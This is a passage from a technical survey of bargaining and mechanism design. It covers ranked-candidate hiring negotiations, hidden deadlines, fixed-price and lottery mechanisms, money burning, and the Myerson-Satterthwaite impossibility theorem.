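With their own rankings, both could rule out 1 and 2, so Nora offers 1, Omar offers 2, and each refuses the other's offer. Omar now has two refusals left and Nora has one. She offers 6, he offers 5 and she offers 3. The other person refuses each time, so they hire 4.

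If the pretended ranking were Nora's real one, she would rule out candidates 4 and 5, Omar would rule out 1, 2 and 6, and they would hire candidate 3.

Omar can't tell which of the two rankings Nora has. If she acts as if she had the other one, he responds as he would to someone who really had it, and they hire 3 instead of 4. She prefers 3, so her original strategy was not a best response to his. Therefore, no ex-post subgame perfect equilibrium exists.

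Nora's pretence works because she and Omar both dislike 1 and 2, and someone has to use refusals on them. When she acts as if she didn't mind them, Omar has to refuse both himself, and she can keep her refusals for 4 and 5.

### Extending the proof to plain ex-post equilibrium

Erlich and colleagues state their theorem for ex-post equilibrium in general, but the proof assumes subgame perfection. In the 2024 version, Hazon and colleagues claim only the narrower result.

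The difference matters because a plain Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat. Suppose both rankings are known and Nora offers 3 at once. If Omar refuses, she plans to keep rejecting 4 and 5 but accept anyone else, even 1 or 2. Refusing would therefore get Omar nobody he likes as much as 3, so he accepts. Nora would hate to carry out the plan, but his acceptance means she never has to. If Omar would refuse anyone outside his top three, neither gains by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It leads to 3 instead of 4, so the equilibrium is no longer unique, and the proof relies on uniqueness.

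What each person can rule out closes the gap. In any Nash equilibrium people do at least as well as they could guarantee on their own, since otherwise they would switch to the strategy with the guarantee. This fixes the result at two pairs of rankings:

- If Nora really has the pretended ranking and Omar has his own, they can rule out everyone but 3 between them. Every Nash equilibrium leads to 3.
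- If Nora has her own ranking and Omar's is 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, she can rule out 1 and 2, and he can rule out 3, 5 and 6. Every Nash equilibrium leads to 4.

Suppose that both have their own rankings from the table and that an ex-post equilibrium exists. Nora can get 3 by acting on her pretended ranking, so the equilibrium must give her 3 or someone she likes better. Omar can get 4, his favourite, by acting as if he had the ranking in the second bullet, so it must give him 4. They cannot hire both, so as long as nobody randomises, the protocol has no ex-post equilibrium and hence no dominant strategies.

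The same conflict arises with just three candidates. Suppose again that Nora ranks them A, B, C and Omar ranks them B, A, C. If she acts as if B were her worst, he has to rule out C and they hire A. If he acts as if A were his worst, she has to rule out C and they hire B. A similar conflict always arises with more than three candidates. With two there is no conflict, because Omar chooses.

Changing the protocol would not help much. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, if people may have any ranking of three or more outcomes, honest reporting can be a dominant strategy for everyone only if the same person's favourite always wins. Because values are private here, the revelation principle extends this limit to the ex-post equilibria of every other protocol that does not randomise. Nora and Omar could let one of them decide alone, but no rule that takes account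 of both rankings when choosing among three or more candidates has an ex-post equilibrium. In the house sale, everyone knows that the buyer prefers a low price and the seller a high one. This excludes most rankings of the possible deals, so the theorem does not rule out the fixed price.

### Playing safe

Without an ex-post equilibrium, Erlich and colleagues turn to maxmin strategies. A maxmin strategy makes a player's worst possible outcome as good as it can be. In this protocol, a player following one never offers a candidate they could still rule out, refuses such a candidate if the other offers one, and accepts anybody else. With six candidates, Nora is sure to get one of her top four and Omar one of his top three, whatever the other does, and no strategy guarantees more. Each needs to know how many candidates there are, but nothing about the other's ranking.

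If both play this way, they hire a candidate neither could rule out. If the candidates Nora can rule out are all different from those Omar can rule out, there is exactly one such candidate, the same one they would hire if the rankings were known. Each candidate both could rule out adds one more possible result. With their rankings, Nora and Omar could each rule out candidates 1 and 2, so they might hire 3, 4 or 5.

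Which of the three they hire depends on offers that the solution concept does not determine. If Nora opens with 5, Omar's maxmin strategy is to accept, even though both of them would rather have 4. Erlich and colleagues suggest the rule of thumb of always offering your favourite among the remaining candidates. Nora would then open with 6, Omar would refuse and offer 4, and she would accept. But had she known his ranking, she would have opened with 3, which he would have accepted. She therefore regrets her opening offer, which cannot happen in an ex-post equilibrium. Someone who plays maxmin is also easy to exploit. If Nora knows Omar's ranking and he plays maxmin, she gets 3, whereas she would get only 4 if both rankings were known.

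Maxmin players guard against anything an opponent might do, including hurting himself to hurt them. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* also considers a less pessimistic concept, robust-optimization equilibrium, in which each person assumes the worst about the other's ranking but expects the other to play their equilibrium strategy. Any two maxmin strategies form such an equilibrium. Nora's worst case is that Omar's ranking is the exact reverse of hers. He then will not settle for anyone outside his top three, who are her bottom three, so she can do no better than her fourth choice, which maxmin already guarantees her.

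Neither concept depends on what people think is likely, so a manager who is nearly sure that her colleague wants candidate 4 has to act as if she had no idea. Nobody yet knows how people bargain over ranked candidates under this protocol when the rankings are hidden. Hazon and colleagues left that case out of their experiments, partly because maxmin strategies allow so many different offers.

### Hidden deadlines

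Negotiators may hide how long they can wait. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) studies two sides who have to split a sum of money. Both know the sum, but each has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. They share the same beliefs about how likely each possible deadline is, and either can make or accept an offer at any moment.

Sandholm and Vulkan show that rational people never agree to share the money. Both wait until the first deadline, when the person facing it gives up everything. This is the only outcome in sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which each choice must be the best from that point on, given what the person has inferred so far.

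Suppose that Nora and Omar have 100,000 dollars to split, and that each deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 100 days. A person who holds out gets everything if the other's deadline comes first, and nothing otherwise. If Nora's deadline is day 60, holding out earns her 60,000 dollars on average, so she would rather hold out than split the money evenly. Only a person whose deadline falls before day 50 would prefer an even split.

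If she offers an even split anyway, Omar infers that her deadline is before day 50. If his is day 40, he will outlast her with probability 40/50, so he refuses. He would accept only if his deadline were before day 25. Nora can work this out too. Her offer matters only if he accepts it, which would mean his deadline is before day 25, so she does better to wait unless hers is before day 12.5. Each step of this reasoning halves the limit, until nobody would want to make the offer. The same reasoning rules out any other division.

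According to Sandholm and Vulkan, an offer signals so much weakness that the other side should never accept it, and anyone whose offer is accepted learns that they offered too much. They find that in most cases a person's payoff does not depend on impatience or attitude to risk. The example shows why the even split still fails when people are cautious. Suppose both are so cautious that 50,000 dollars for certain is worth as much to them as a 70% chance of the whole sum. The limit now shrinks by 30% at each step instead of 50%, but it still goes to zero.

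### A protocol that makes waiting unnecessary to think about

Holding out until one's own deadline and then conceding is an ex-post equilibrium of this bargaining. If Nora learns that her deadline is the earlier one, she still can't get anything from Omar, who accepts nothing less than the whole sum. If hers is the later one, she gets the whole sum. The strategy isn't dominant, because if Omar would foolishly accept an even split, Nora should offer one when her deadline is early.

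By the revelation principle, a mediator can remove this temptation by doing the waiting for the bargainers, and Sandholm and Vulkan present a protocol that produces the same outcome in dominant strategies. A simple protocol that does so involves no offers. Each person reports a deadline to the mediator, and when the earlier deadline arrives, the mediator gives the whole sum to the person who reported the later one.

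Suppose Nora's deadline is day 40. If she reports day 30, she loses the money whenever Omar reports a day between 30 and 40, and she never gains anything. If she reports day 60, the outcome changes only when Omar reports a day between 40 and 60. She then wins, but the money comes after day 40, when it is no use to her. So, exact ties aside, reporting her true deadline is at least as good as any other report, whatever Omar does. The budget balances, and nobody ends up worse off than with no deal.

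Honesty works here because a false deadline can win Nora the money only when it is too late for her to want it. A false ranking has no such drawback, because she likes candidate 3 just as much if she got him by pretending. The deadline case also has much less hidden information, since each person knows the other wants all the money and the only secret is a date. In the hiring case, the whole ranking is secret, and Omar has to take seriously any ranking that Nora acts on.

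Dominant strategies also depend on the blunt way the money is divided. Suppose the mediator instead split it in proportion to the reported deadlines and paid it on the earlier one. If Omar reports day 30 and Nora honestly reports day 40, she gets four sevenths of the money. If she reports day 100 instead, she gets ten thirteenths, still on day 30. A compromise of this kind gives her a reason to lie even about a single date.

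## One seller and one buyer: dominant strategies leave only a fixed price

With hidden deadlines, a mediator could restore dominant strategies by changing the rules. In the house sale, splitting the difference leaves neither trader with a dominant strategy, so a designer might try other rules, such as ten rounds of talks, a broker, or a lottery. By the revelation principle, she need only consider direct mechanisms in which the seller reports $s$, the buyer reports $b$, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both. Because values are private, requiring only ex-post equilibrium would not give her more mechanisms to choose from.

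### An efficient rule that needs outside money

Efficient trade is easy if an outsider will subsidize it. The house is sold whenever $b > s$, the buyer pays the seller's report, the seller receives the buyer's report, and the outsider covers the difference. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both sides. Parco and Murphy had students bargain under a subsidy of this kind.

Suppose the seller values the good at 0.3 and the buyer values it at 0.8. The buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and the outsider adds the missing 0.5. Each trader gains 0.5, although the sale creates only 0.5 in total. The shortfall is $b - s$ whenever they trade, so in the uniform example the outsider pays 1/6 per pair on average, which equals the average gain from trade.

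Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, point out that the two traders can also coordinate their reports to extract a larger subsidy. A seller who values the good at 0.45 and a buyer who values it at 0.5 could report 0 and 1. The buyer would then pay nothing, the seller would receive 1, and they could share the money.

The outsider can't recover the money through fees. Charging the buyer a fee that depends only on the seller's report wouldn't change the buyer's incentives, but a buyer whose value is below $s$ would pay the fee without getting the house.

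No efficient rule avoids the shortfall. Suppose again that the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8. If the buyer reported 0.31, an efficient rule would still sell her the house, and it could charge her at most 0.31, because a buyer who really values it at 0.31 must not lose. Her price after an honest report therefore cannot exceed 0.31 either, or she would lie. The same holds for any report above 0.3, so she pays at most 0.3. A symmetric argument shows that the seller receives at least 0.8. Čopič (2006), in *Robust Bilateral Trade and an Essay on Awareness as an Equilibrium Notion*, a thesis whose first chapter is joint work with Clara Ponsatí, uses this argument to show that no rule can be efficient, truthful, voluntary and balanced. Myerson and Satterthwaite had already proved a harder version for Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

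### Why a balanced budget leaves one price

A designer without outside money has to give up some worthwhile sales, and requiring dominant strategies limits her further. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, study one seller and one buyer of an indivisible good, with private values and traders who care about their average gain in money. Suppose both traders have dominant strategies, neither ends up worse off at any pair of values, and the buyer always pays exactly what the seller receives. Then the rule is essentially a fixed-price mechanism, in which the price is set beforehand and the good is sold only if both traders accept the price.

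The proof is short for rules that do not randomise. If there is no sale, nobody pays anything, because any payment would leave the payer worse off.

Next, the price a buyer pays when she trades depends only on the seller's report. Suppose instead that, for the same seller's report, she would pay 0.5 after reporting 0.7 but only 0.4 after reporting 0.6. A buyer who values the house at 0.7 would then report 0.6. For the same reason, the price the seller receives depends only on the buyer's report. Since the budget balances, these two prices are equal in every sale.

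Now suppose that two pairs trade at different prices. Ann buys from Carl at 0.4, and Beth buys from Dan at 0.6. If Beth meets Carl, he can sell to her for 0.6 by reporting Dan's value. The house is worth at most 0.4 to Carl, since he was willing to sell it to Ann, so he would lie unless an honest report also led to a sale. But Carl's report alone determines what a buyer pays in a sale with him, which is 0.4, and Beth's report alone determines what a seller receives in a sale with her, which is 0.6. Somebody would have to add the missing 0.2. Hence all sales take place at one price $p$.

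Finally, a buyer and seller who would both strictly gain at $p$ always trade. If Ann and Carl trade at $p$, any seller with a value below $p$ could sell to Ann by reporting Carl's value, so an honest report must also get him the sale. Any buyer with a value above $p$ could then buy from that seller by reporting Ann's value, so an honest report must also let her buy. The rule can vary only in whether traders whose value is exactly $p$ trade, and they are indifferent.

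The analysis of sealed offers also paired Beth with Carl, to rule out ex-post equilibria with more than one price. Here the same pairing rules out every protocol that does not randomise. The proof would fail if an outsider could contribute 0.2, as the subsidised rule shows.

### Drawing the price at random

A designer can also draw the price at random, independently of the reports, and then ask both traders whether they accept it. Honesty is still dominant because it is best at every possible price. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a seller with value 0.3 and a buyer with value 0.8 trade with probability 0.5, and the average price when they do is 0.55. In general, when $b > s$, they trade with probability $b - s$ at an average price of $(s+b)/2$.

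Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, describe an equivalent rule that looks quite different. The traders report their values, and with probability $b - s$ they trade at exactly the midpoint. This is the price from the sealed-offer protocol, where everybody shades, yet now nobody does. A buyer who reports $r$ against a seller at $s$ expects

$$(r-s)\left(b - \frac{s+r}{2}\right),$$

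and the derivative of this with respect to $r$ is $b - r$, so she does best to report $r = b$. A lower report still gets her a better price, but it also reduces her chance of a sale, and the loss outweighs the better price.

Could a more elaborate use of chance achieve something that no lottery over prices can? Write $\varphi(s,b)$ for the probability of a sale. If a buyer's value rises by a tiny amount, her expected gain rises by that amount times $\varphi$, since her report was already the best one and adjusting it adds nothing. When her value equals the seller's, there is nothing to gain. Her expected gain is therefore the integral of $\varphi(s,z)$ over values $z$ from $s$ to $b$. The same reasoning gives the seller's expected gain, and a balanced budget means that the two gains add up to what trade creates:

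$$\int_s^b \varphi(s,z)\,dz + \int_s^b \varphi(z,b)\,dz = (b-s)\,\varphi(s,b).$$

Assume that the probability of a sale, $\varphi(s,b)$, varies smoothly and falls to zero as $b$ approaches $s$. Differentiating once with respect to $b$ and once with respect to $s$ gives $\partial^2\varphi/\partial s\,\partial b = 0$, so the effect of the buyer's report on the chance of a sale does not depend on the seller's report. Therefore $\varphi(s,b) = F(b) - F(s)$ for some increasing function $F$, which is the probability that a price drawn from the distribution $F$ lands between $s$ and $b$.

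Hagerty and Rogerson proved their theorem for smooth rules, for rules that do not randomise, and for rules whose probabilities change in steps. Čopič and Ponsatí removed these restrictions. They approximate an arbitrary rule by step functions, in which each drop in the chance of a sale as the seller's value rises equals the probability that a lottery puts on one price. For every rule that meets the conditions, some lottery over fixed prices gives each trader the same expected gain as the rule does at every pair of values.

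They also show that no such lottery is better than another for all traders unless the worse one puts probability on prices that nobody would accept. A price of 0.4 allows trade between a seller who values the good at 0.3 and a buyer who values it at 0.45, while a price of 0.6 allows trade between a seller at 0.5 and a buyer at 0.7. To choose between these prices, the designer needs some idea of how common each kind of pair is.

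If she knows the distribution, randomising doesn't help her. In the uniform example, the lottery over all prices yields

$$\int_0^1 g^2(1-g)\,dg = \frac{1}{12}$$

per pair, where $g$ is the gap $b - s$. This is half of the 1/6 that efficient trade would create, against 1/8 for a price of 1/2. A lottery's average gain is the average of what its prices would yield separately, so its best price always does at least as well. What the lottery offers in return is that every pair with $b > s$ has some chance of trading, while a seller at 0.6 and a buyer at 0.9 never trade at a price of 1/2.

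The gains per pair in the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer protocol still exceed those from the best fixed price by 1/64. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, put this difference at 9.375% of the efficient gains.

Traders who dislike risk can trade more often under a truthful rule. Suppose a gain of $x$ is worth $x^\gamma$ to each of them, with $\gamma$ below 1. A rule under which they trade at the midpoint with probability $(b-s)^\gamma$ is then truthful, because the buyer's payoff is the earlier expression raised to the power $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a pair whose values differ by 0.25 trades half the time instead of a quarter. The average gain in the uniform example is $1/((\gamma+2)(\gamma+3))$, which exceeds 1/8 once $\gamma$ is below about 0.37. Čopič finds that such rules approach full efficiency as traders become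 more averse to risk. A cautious buyer is less willing to risk losing the house, so a smaller chance of no sale is enough to keep her honest. He suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that this may be why shops post prices for small things and people haggle over houses.

### More traders, fewer values, more goods

Hagerty and Rogerson conjectured that fixed prices would also be the only option with more than two traders. Yoon (2021), in *Robust double auction mechanisms*, refutes this with one seller and two buyers. The price is the lower of the two buyers' reports, and the buyer with the higher report gets the house if the seller's value is below that price. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyers' values are 0.7 and 0.5, the house sells for 0.5. The losing buyer's report sets the price, as in a second-price auction, so neither the seller nor the winning buyer can influence it. The budget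 balances, and reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. Yoon shows that fixed prices are again the only option if we also require that nobody can change what happens to others without changing what happens to herself.

The theorem also needs a continuous range of values if the rules may randomise. In Myerson's sale, where the object is worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 100 or 20 to the buyer, honesty was a Bayes-Nash equilibrium but not an ex-post one. Honesty becomes dominant if we keep the prices but lower the chance of a sale between an eager and a reluctant trader from 5/6 to 5/8. Against an eager buyer, an eager seller now earns 50 dollars by telling the truth and $5/8 \times 80 = 50$ by pretending to be reluctant. Against a reluctant buyer, he earns 12.50 by telling the truth and nothing by pretending. The same holds for an eager buyer. A reluctant trader would lose money by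 posing as eager.

No lottery over prices reproduces this rule. A reluctant buyer accepts prices up to 20 and a reluctant seller accepts prices from 80, so no single price suits both. Under a lottery, the chance that a reluctant buyer trades with an eager seller and the chance that a reluctant seller trades with an eager buyer therefore add up to at most 1. Under this rule they add up to 1.25. If all four combinations are equally likely, average gains from trade are 31.25 dollars per pair, compared with 30 for the best fixed price and 35 for efficient trade. In this example, the eager seller can tell only one lie. With a continuous range of values, he could also claim to be slightly less eager, and the rule would have to make every such lie unprofitable.

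Kargar, Bayrak and Pınar (2018), in *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types*, show in general that fixed prices are not the only truthful and voluntary rules for finitely many values. They also show that full efficiency is possible only when the lowest buyer value above some seller value is at least as high as the highest seller value below some buyer value. Any price between the two then achieves it. If the seller's value is 10 or 40 and the buyer's is 50 or 90, a price of 45 is fully efficient. If the seller's value is 10 or 70 and the buyer's is 30 or 90, no balanced rule with dominant strategies is fully efficient. If the rules do not randomise, the proof with Beth and Carl also works for finitely many values, and Pınar (2018), in *Robust trading mechanisms over 0/1 polytopes*, likewise finds that the best balanced rules are fixed prices.

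With several goods, the designer has even less choice. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana study a seller and a buyer who can trade several units of different goods, where each extra unit is worth less to the buyer and costs the seller more to give up. If the rules do not randomise, a third party has to choose a basic bundle, say one table with four chairs, and a price for it. Each trader states how many bundles they want to trade, and they trade the smaller number.

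Posting separate prices for a table and a sofa, and letting the traders exchange whatever both have ticked, can leave the buyer without a dominant strategy. Suppose she has room for only one of them and prefers the sofa, while the seller will sell only the table. If she ticks the sofa she gets nothing, and if she had known his type she would have ticked the table. Offering a single bundle avoids this problem because she doesn't have to choose between the items.

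### What the best fixed price secures

In the uniform example, the best fixed price achieves 75% of the gains from trade. For other distributions, suppose that the designer knows how likely each value is and that the buyer's and seller's values are independent.

If both values come from the same distribution, she can always collect at least half. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a value is at most $x$. A number $x$ lies between the seller's value and a higher buyer's value with probability $F(x)(1-F(x))$, so efficient trade creates the integral of $F(1-F)$ over all $x$. A price at the median $m$ gives

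$$\frac12\int_0^m F(x)\,dx + \frac12\int_m^\infty (1-F(x))\,dx,$$

because each side accepts half the time. Since $F(1-F)$ is never larger than $F$ or than $1-F$, this is at least half of the efficient total. Kang and Vondrák credit this argument to Preston McAfee and prove that the best price is in fact the mean, which does at least as well as the median.

If the two distributions differ, no such guarantee exists. Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski found a family of examples, which Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, use again. Both values lie between 0 and some large number $t$. The buyer's density is proportional to $e^{-b}$ and the seller's to $e^{s}$, so most buyers are near 0 and most sellers near $t$. The density of a pair then depends only on the gap $g = b - s$, and is $\lambda^2 e^{-t}e^{-g}$, with $\lambda = 1/(1-e^{-t})$.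 Pairs with gap $g$ are spread evenly over a stretch of length $t - g$, so efficient trade creates

$$\lambda^2 e^{-t}\int_0^t g\,e^{-g}(t-g)\,dg \;\ge\; \lambda^2 e^{-t}(t-2).$$

A fixed price $p$ serves only pairs with $s$ below it and $b$ above it. If $x$ is the distance from $s$ up to $p$ and $y$ the distance from $p$ up to $b$, those pairs gain at most

$$\lambda^2 e^{-t}\int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty (x+y)\,e^{-(x+y)}\,dx\,dy = 2\lambda^2 e^{-t}.$$

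The best fixed price therefore achieves at most a share $2/(t-2)$ of the gains, which is 10% for $t = 22$ and 1% for $t = 202$. Most of the gains come from pairs whose values are within a few units of each other. These pairs are scattered along the whole line, and only the few whose values straddle the fixed price can trade.

With $t = 22$, though, the buyer values the good more than the seller does in only about six pairs out of a billion. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, calculate how the guarantee depends on the possible gain from trade. If efficient trade would on average add as much as the good is worth to the seller, the best fixed price always secures at least 54% of that gain. The guaranteed share is 36% if trade would add a tenth as much, and 26% if it would add a hundredth. It falls to zero very slowly as the possible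 gain shrinks. In the uniform example, trade would add a third of the seller's average value, and a price of 1/2 yields 75% of the possible gain, well above the worst-case guarantee.

Many researchers instead measure total welfare, the value of the good to whoever ends up with it. This measure is more lenient because it includes the house's value to a seller who keeps it. In the uniform example, efficient trade gives an average welfare of 2/3, and a fixed price of 1/2 gives 5/8, which is 94% of the efficient level. Banning trade would give 75% of that level.

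On this measure fixed prices do have a guarantee, which earlier work had placed between 0.7292 and 0.73805. In September 2026 Lin and colleagues showed with computer-checked proofs that the exact figure is 0.738024, and Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai independently proved the same result. In the worst cases the buyer's value is almost always ordinary but, very rarely, enormous, and the seller's possible values are spread over the ordinary range. A low price then shuts out many sellers, and a high price shuts out nearly all buyers. With two units to sell, the guarantee falls below 0.7291.

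Balanced rules with dominant strategies are all lotteries over fixed prices, so none can guarantee more than 0.738024 either. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) reach 0.746 in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, but with a rule that gives only one trader a dominant strategy.

### Lotteries that burn money

The last condition to relax is the balanced budget. Suppose a broker may charge the buyer more than she pays the seller, but not less, and neither trader ever gets the difference back. Economists call this burning money. Without randomisation, it is pure loss. Suppose a seller at 0.1 sells to a buyer at 0.4, and a seller at 0.6 sells to a buyer at 0.9. By the argument about Beth and Carl, the seller at 0.1 must also sell to the buyer at 0.9. In that trade the buyer would pay at most 0.4 and the seller would receive at least 0.6, so the broker would need a subsidy. Without a subsidy, therefore,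 no seller who ever trades can have a value above that of any buyer who ever trades. A single price between the two groups allows all the same trades without burning any money. Babaioff and colleagues trace this result to Moritz Drexl and Andreas Kleiner (2015).

With randomisation the picture changes. Here is a small rule built on the idea in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*. Buyers below 0.49 and sellers above 0.51 never trade, and the others trade as follows:

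| | Buyer from 0.49 up to 0.9 | Buyer at 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seller at 0.1 or less | Sale with probability 40/41; she pays 0.49, he receives 0.10 | Certain sale; she pays 0.50, he receives 0.50 |
| Seller above 0.1, up to 0.51 | No sale | Sale with probability 40/41; she pays 0.90, he receives 0.51 |

When the seller's cost is 0.1 or less, the buyer in effect chooses between a near-certain sale at 0.49 and a certain one at 0.50. The extra certainty is worth the extra cent exactly when her value is at least 0.9. The seller's choice against a high-value buyer is symmetric, so truthful reporting is dominant for both. The broker never needs a subsidy, and she keeps 0.39 from each sale in two of the cells.

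Under this rule, a seller who values the good at 0.1 and a buyer who values it at 0.49 trade with probability 40/41, and so do a seller at 0.51 and a buyer at 0.9. Any fixed price lets at most one of these pairs trade, so under a lottery over fixed prices their probabilities of trading add up to at most 1, compared with nearly 2 here. But the broker takes the entire gain from both pairs, and most other traders do no better than they would at a fixed price of 0.5.

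Babaioff and colleagues need a longer chain for the traders to profit. They choose a grid of prices and round the seller's report up and the buyer's report down to thresholds next to the grid points. The probability of a sale depends only on how many steps the buyer's point lies above the seller's, and each extra step multiplies that probability by a factor slightly above 1. On the grid 0, 3/8, 1/2, 5/8, 1, the factor is about 1.25, and a seller at 0.2 and a buyer at 0.7 are two steps apart and trade with probability 0.64. The grid is spaced so that every positive probability is above one half.

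Traders one step apart still lose nearly everything to the broker, but traders at thresholds two or more steps apart keep more than half of the gains their sale could create. However long the grid is, a single price falls between the values of at most three of the pairs that are two steps apart. So Babaioff and colleagues choose distributions under which nearly all the gains come from such pairs, with each pair contributing equally. The seller's value is usually near a high grid point and the buyer's near a low one, so pairs more than two steps apart are very rare. On these distributions their rule leaves the traders, who benefit equally, more than an eighth of the efficient gains, while the share that any balanced rule collects shrinks towards zero as the grid grows.

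The result, published in November 2026, settles a question that Schwartz and Wen (2018) raised in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*. They found a rule with leftover money that beats every fixed price when the traders' values are correlated, and they suspected that this was impossible with independent values.

Even so, burning money does not provide a constant share of the gains from trade. If the budget may run a surplus but not a deficit, the equation for lotteries becomes an inequality:

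$$\int_s^b \varphi(s,z)\,dz + \int_s^b \varphi(z,b)\,dz \;\le\; (b-s)\,\varphi(s,b).$$

So if people with close values trade often, people whose values are further apart must trade even more often. In the Blumrosen-Dobzinski example, most of the gains come from pairs with close values, spread along the whole line, so the required probability of trade would eventually exceed 1. For $t = 1000$, a rule that burns money achieves at most about 6% of the gains, even if the burnt money counts as a gain, while a fixed price achieves at most 0.2%.

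In practice, the designer also has to know the distributions to choose a grid that helps, even though honesty does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The traders have to let a broker keep money that they could have shared by dealing privately. When values are independent, a fixed price secures 0.738 of total welfare, so burning money can raise the traders' total by a factor of at most 1.355. Babaioff and colleagues show that the largest possible factor is above 1, but its exact size is an open problem.

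## The same sale when one trader, or neither, has a dominant strategy

If both traders must have dominant strategies and the budget must balance in every sale, a designer can do no better than a fixed price, which for some distributions of the traders' values achieves almost none of the gains from trade. She can do better by requiring honesty to be best only on average, either for both traders or for one while the other keeps a dominant strategy. Even relaxing the requirement for both does not make trade fully efficient.

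### Why honesty costs more than trade creates

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the limit in 1983. Suppose the two values are independent, each is spread over an interval without gaps, and both traders care about their average gain in money. Suppose also that trade would be worthwhile for some pairs but that nobody can be sure of this in advance, because the lowest buyer value lies below the highest seller value. Then no rule meets all of these conditions:

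- The house changes hands exactly when $b > s$.
- Honest reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.
- No type of either trader expects to lose by taking part.
- On average, the rule needs no outside money.

The proof adds up what each type must gain in order to stay honest. Let $U_B(b)$ be the gain that a buyer with value $b$ expects, and $x_B(b)$ her chance of getting the house, averaged over sellers. She could pose as a buyer whose value is lower by a small amount $\varepsilon$. She would then buy as often as that buyer and pay the same, but the house is worth $\varepsilon$ more to her, so she would expect $U_B(b-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, x_B(b-\varepsilon)$. Honesty has to give her at least as much. Adding up these steps from 0 to $b$ gives

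$$U_B(b) \;\ge\; \int_0^b x_B(t)\,dt.$$

In the uniform example, efficient trade means that a buyer with value $b$ gets the house with probability $b$, so he must expect a gain of at least $b^2/2$, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. A seller with value $s$ can pose as one with a slightly higher value, so he must expect a gain of at least $(1-s)^2/2$, which also averages 1/6. Each pair therefore needs 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6. The missing 1/6 is the subsidy that an outsider had to pay when both traders had dominant strategies and trade was efficient. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that an honest buyer and an honest seller must each receive the entire gains from trade.

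The argument holds for any payment scheme, because once the designer has decided who trades with whom, she has also determined how much each type must gain, up to a constant.

Ausubel and colleagues do the same accounting for any distributions. Let $\underline{b}$ be the lowest buyer value and $\bar{s}$ the highest seller value, and write $(z)_+$ for $z$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. Under efficient trade, the traders together need at least

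$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(b-s)_+] - \mathbb{E}[(\underline{b}-s)_+] - \mathbb{E}[(b-\bar{s})_+].$$

This is more than trade creates, because $(b-s)_+$ is at least $(\underline{b}-s)_+ + (b-\bar{s})_+$ for every pair, and strictly greater for almost every pair that would gain from trade. If both terms are positive, their sum is $b-s$ minus the overlap $\bar{s}-\underline{b}$. If only one is positive, it is at most $b-s$, since $b \ge \underline{b}$ and $s \le \bar{s}$.

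### What the theorem needs

Efficient trade can be possible when any one of these conditions fails. If every buyer value is at least as high as every seller value, trading at a single price between them is efficient. If the values have gaps, a trader cannot pretend to have a slightly different value, and full efficiency is sometimes possible, as it was with sellers at 10 or 70 and buyers at 30 or 90. Ausubel and colleagues say efficient trade may be possible when the values are correlated. It is also possible when the traders know each other's values but not how much the other loses from delay, since they can trade at a price between the two values.

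Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed people can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on what they would pay. When two such people value the good almost equally, efficiency may require a lottery over who gets it. The paper's conference version uses the odds of that lottery to give them an incentive to report their values truthfully.

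The theorem also assumes that one person owns the whole house at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that equal co-owners can divide their property efficiently. Suppose each owns half, and both values are uniform between 0 and 1. An efficient division gives the whole house to whoever values it more, so an owner with value $v$ gains half a house with probability $v$ and gives up half otherwise. Her share changes by $v - 1/2$ on average. To take part and report her value honestly, she must expect a gain of at least $(v-1/2)^2/2$, which averages 1/24 over all values. The two owners together need 1/12, and the reallocation creates 1/6 on average, which is more than enough. An owner with a middling value does not know whether she will end up buying or selling, so she has little reason to overstate or understate her value.

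Ausubel and colleagues note that if both traders discount the future at the same rate $r$, a sale after a delay of $t$ is worth as much to them as an immediate sale with probability $e^{-rt}$. Any limit on one-shot rules therefore also applies to bargaining that lasts for months.

### The budget condition and the best possible rule

The same accounting shows which inefficient rules are feasible. Selling to a buyer with value $t$ makes it more attractive for every buyer above $t$ to pose as her, so all of them must gain more. Let $F_B$ and $f_B$ be the distribution and density of the buyer's value, and $F_S$ and $f_S$ those of the seller's. Averaged out, a sale to a buyer at $b$ brings in at most $\psi_B(b) = b - (1-F_B(b))/f_B(b)$, which economists call her virtual value, and a purchase from a seller at $s$ costs at least $\psi_S(s) = s + F_S(s)/f_S(s)$. A rule that makes a sale with probability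 $\varphi(s,b)$ can pay for itself only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi_B(b) - \psi_S(s))\,\varphi(s,b)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this condition is also sufficient, provided that, on average, buyers with higher values buy no less often and sellers with higher values sell no more often. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend the result to arbitrary distributions and construct payments under which, for every pair of reports, the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives.

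In the uniform example, the difference $\psi_B(b) - \psi_S(s)$ equals $2g - 1$, where $g$ is the gap $b - s$. The budget condition therefore requires the average gap among the pairs that trade to be at least 1/2, but under efficient trade it is only 1/3.

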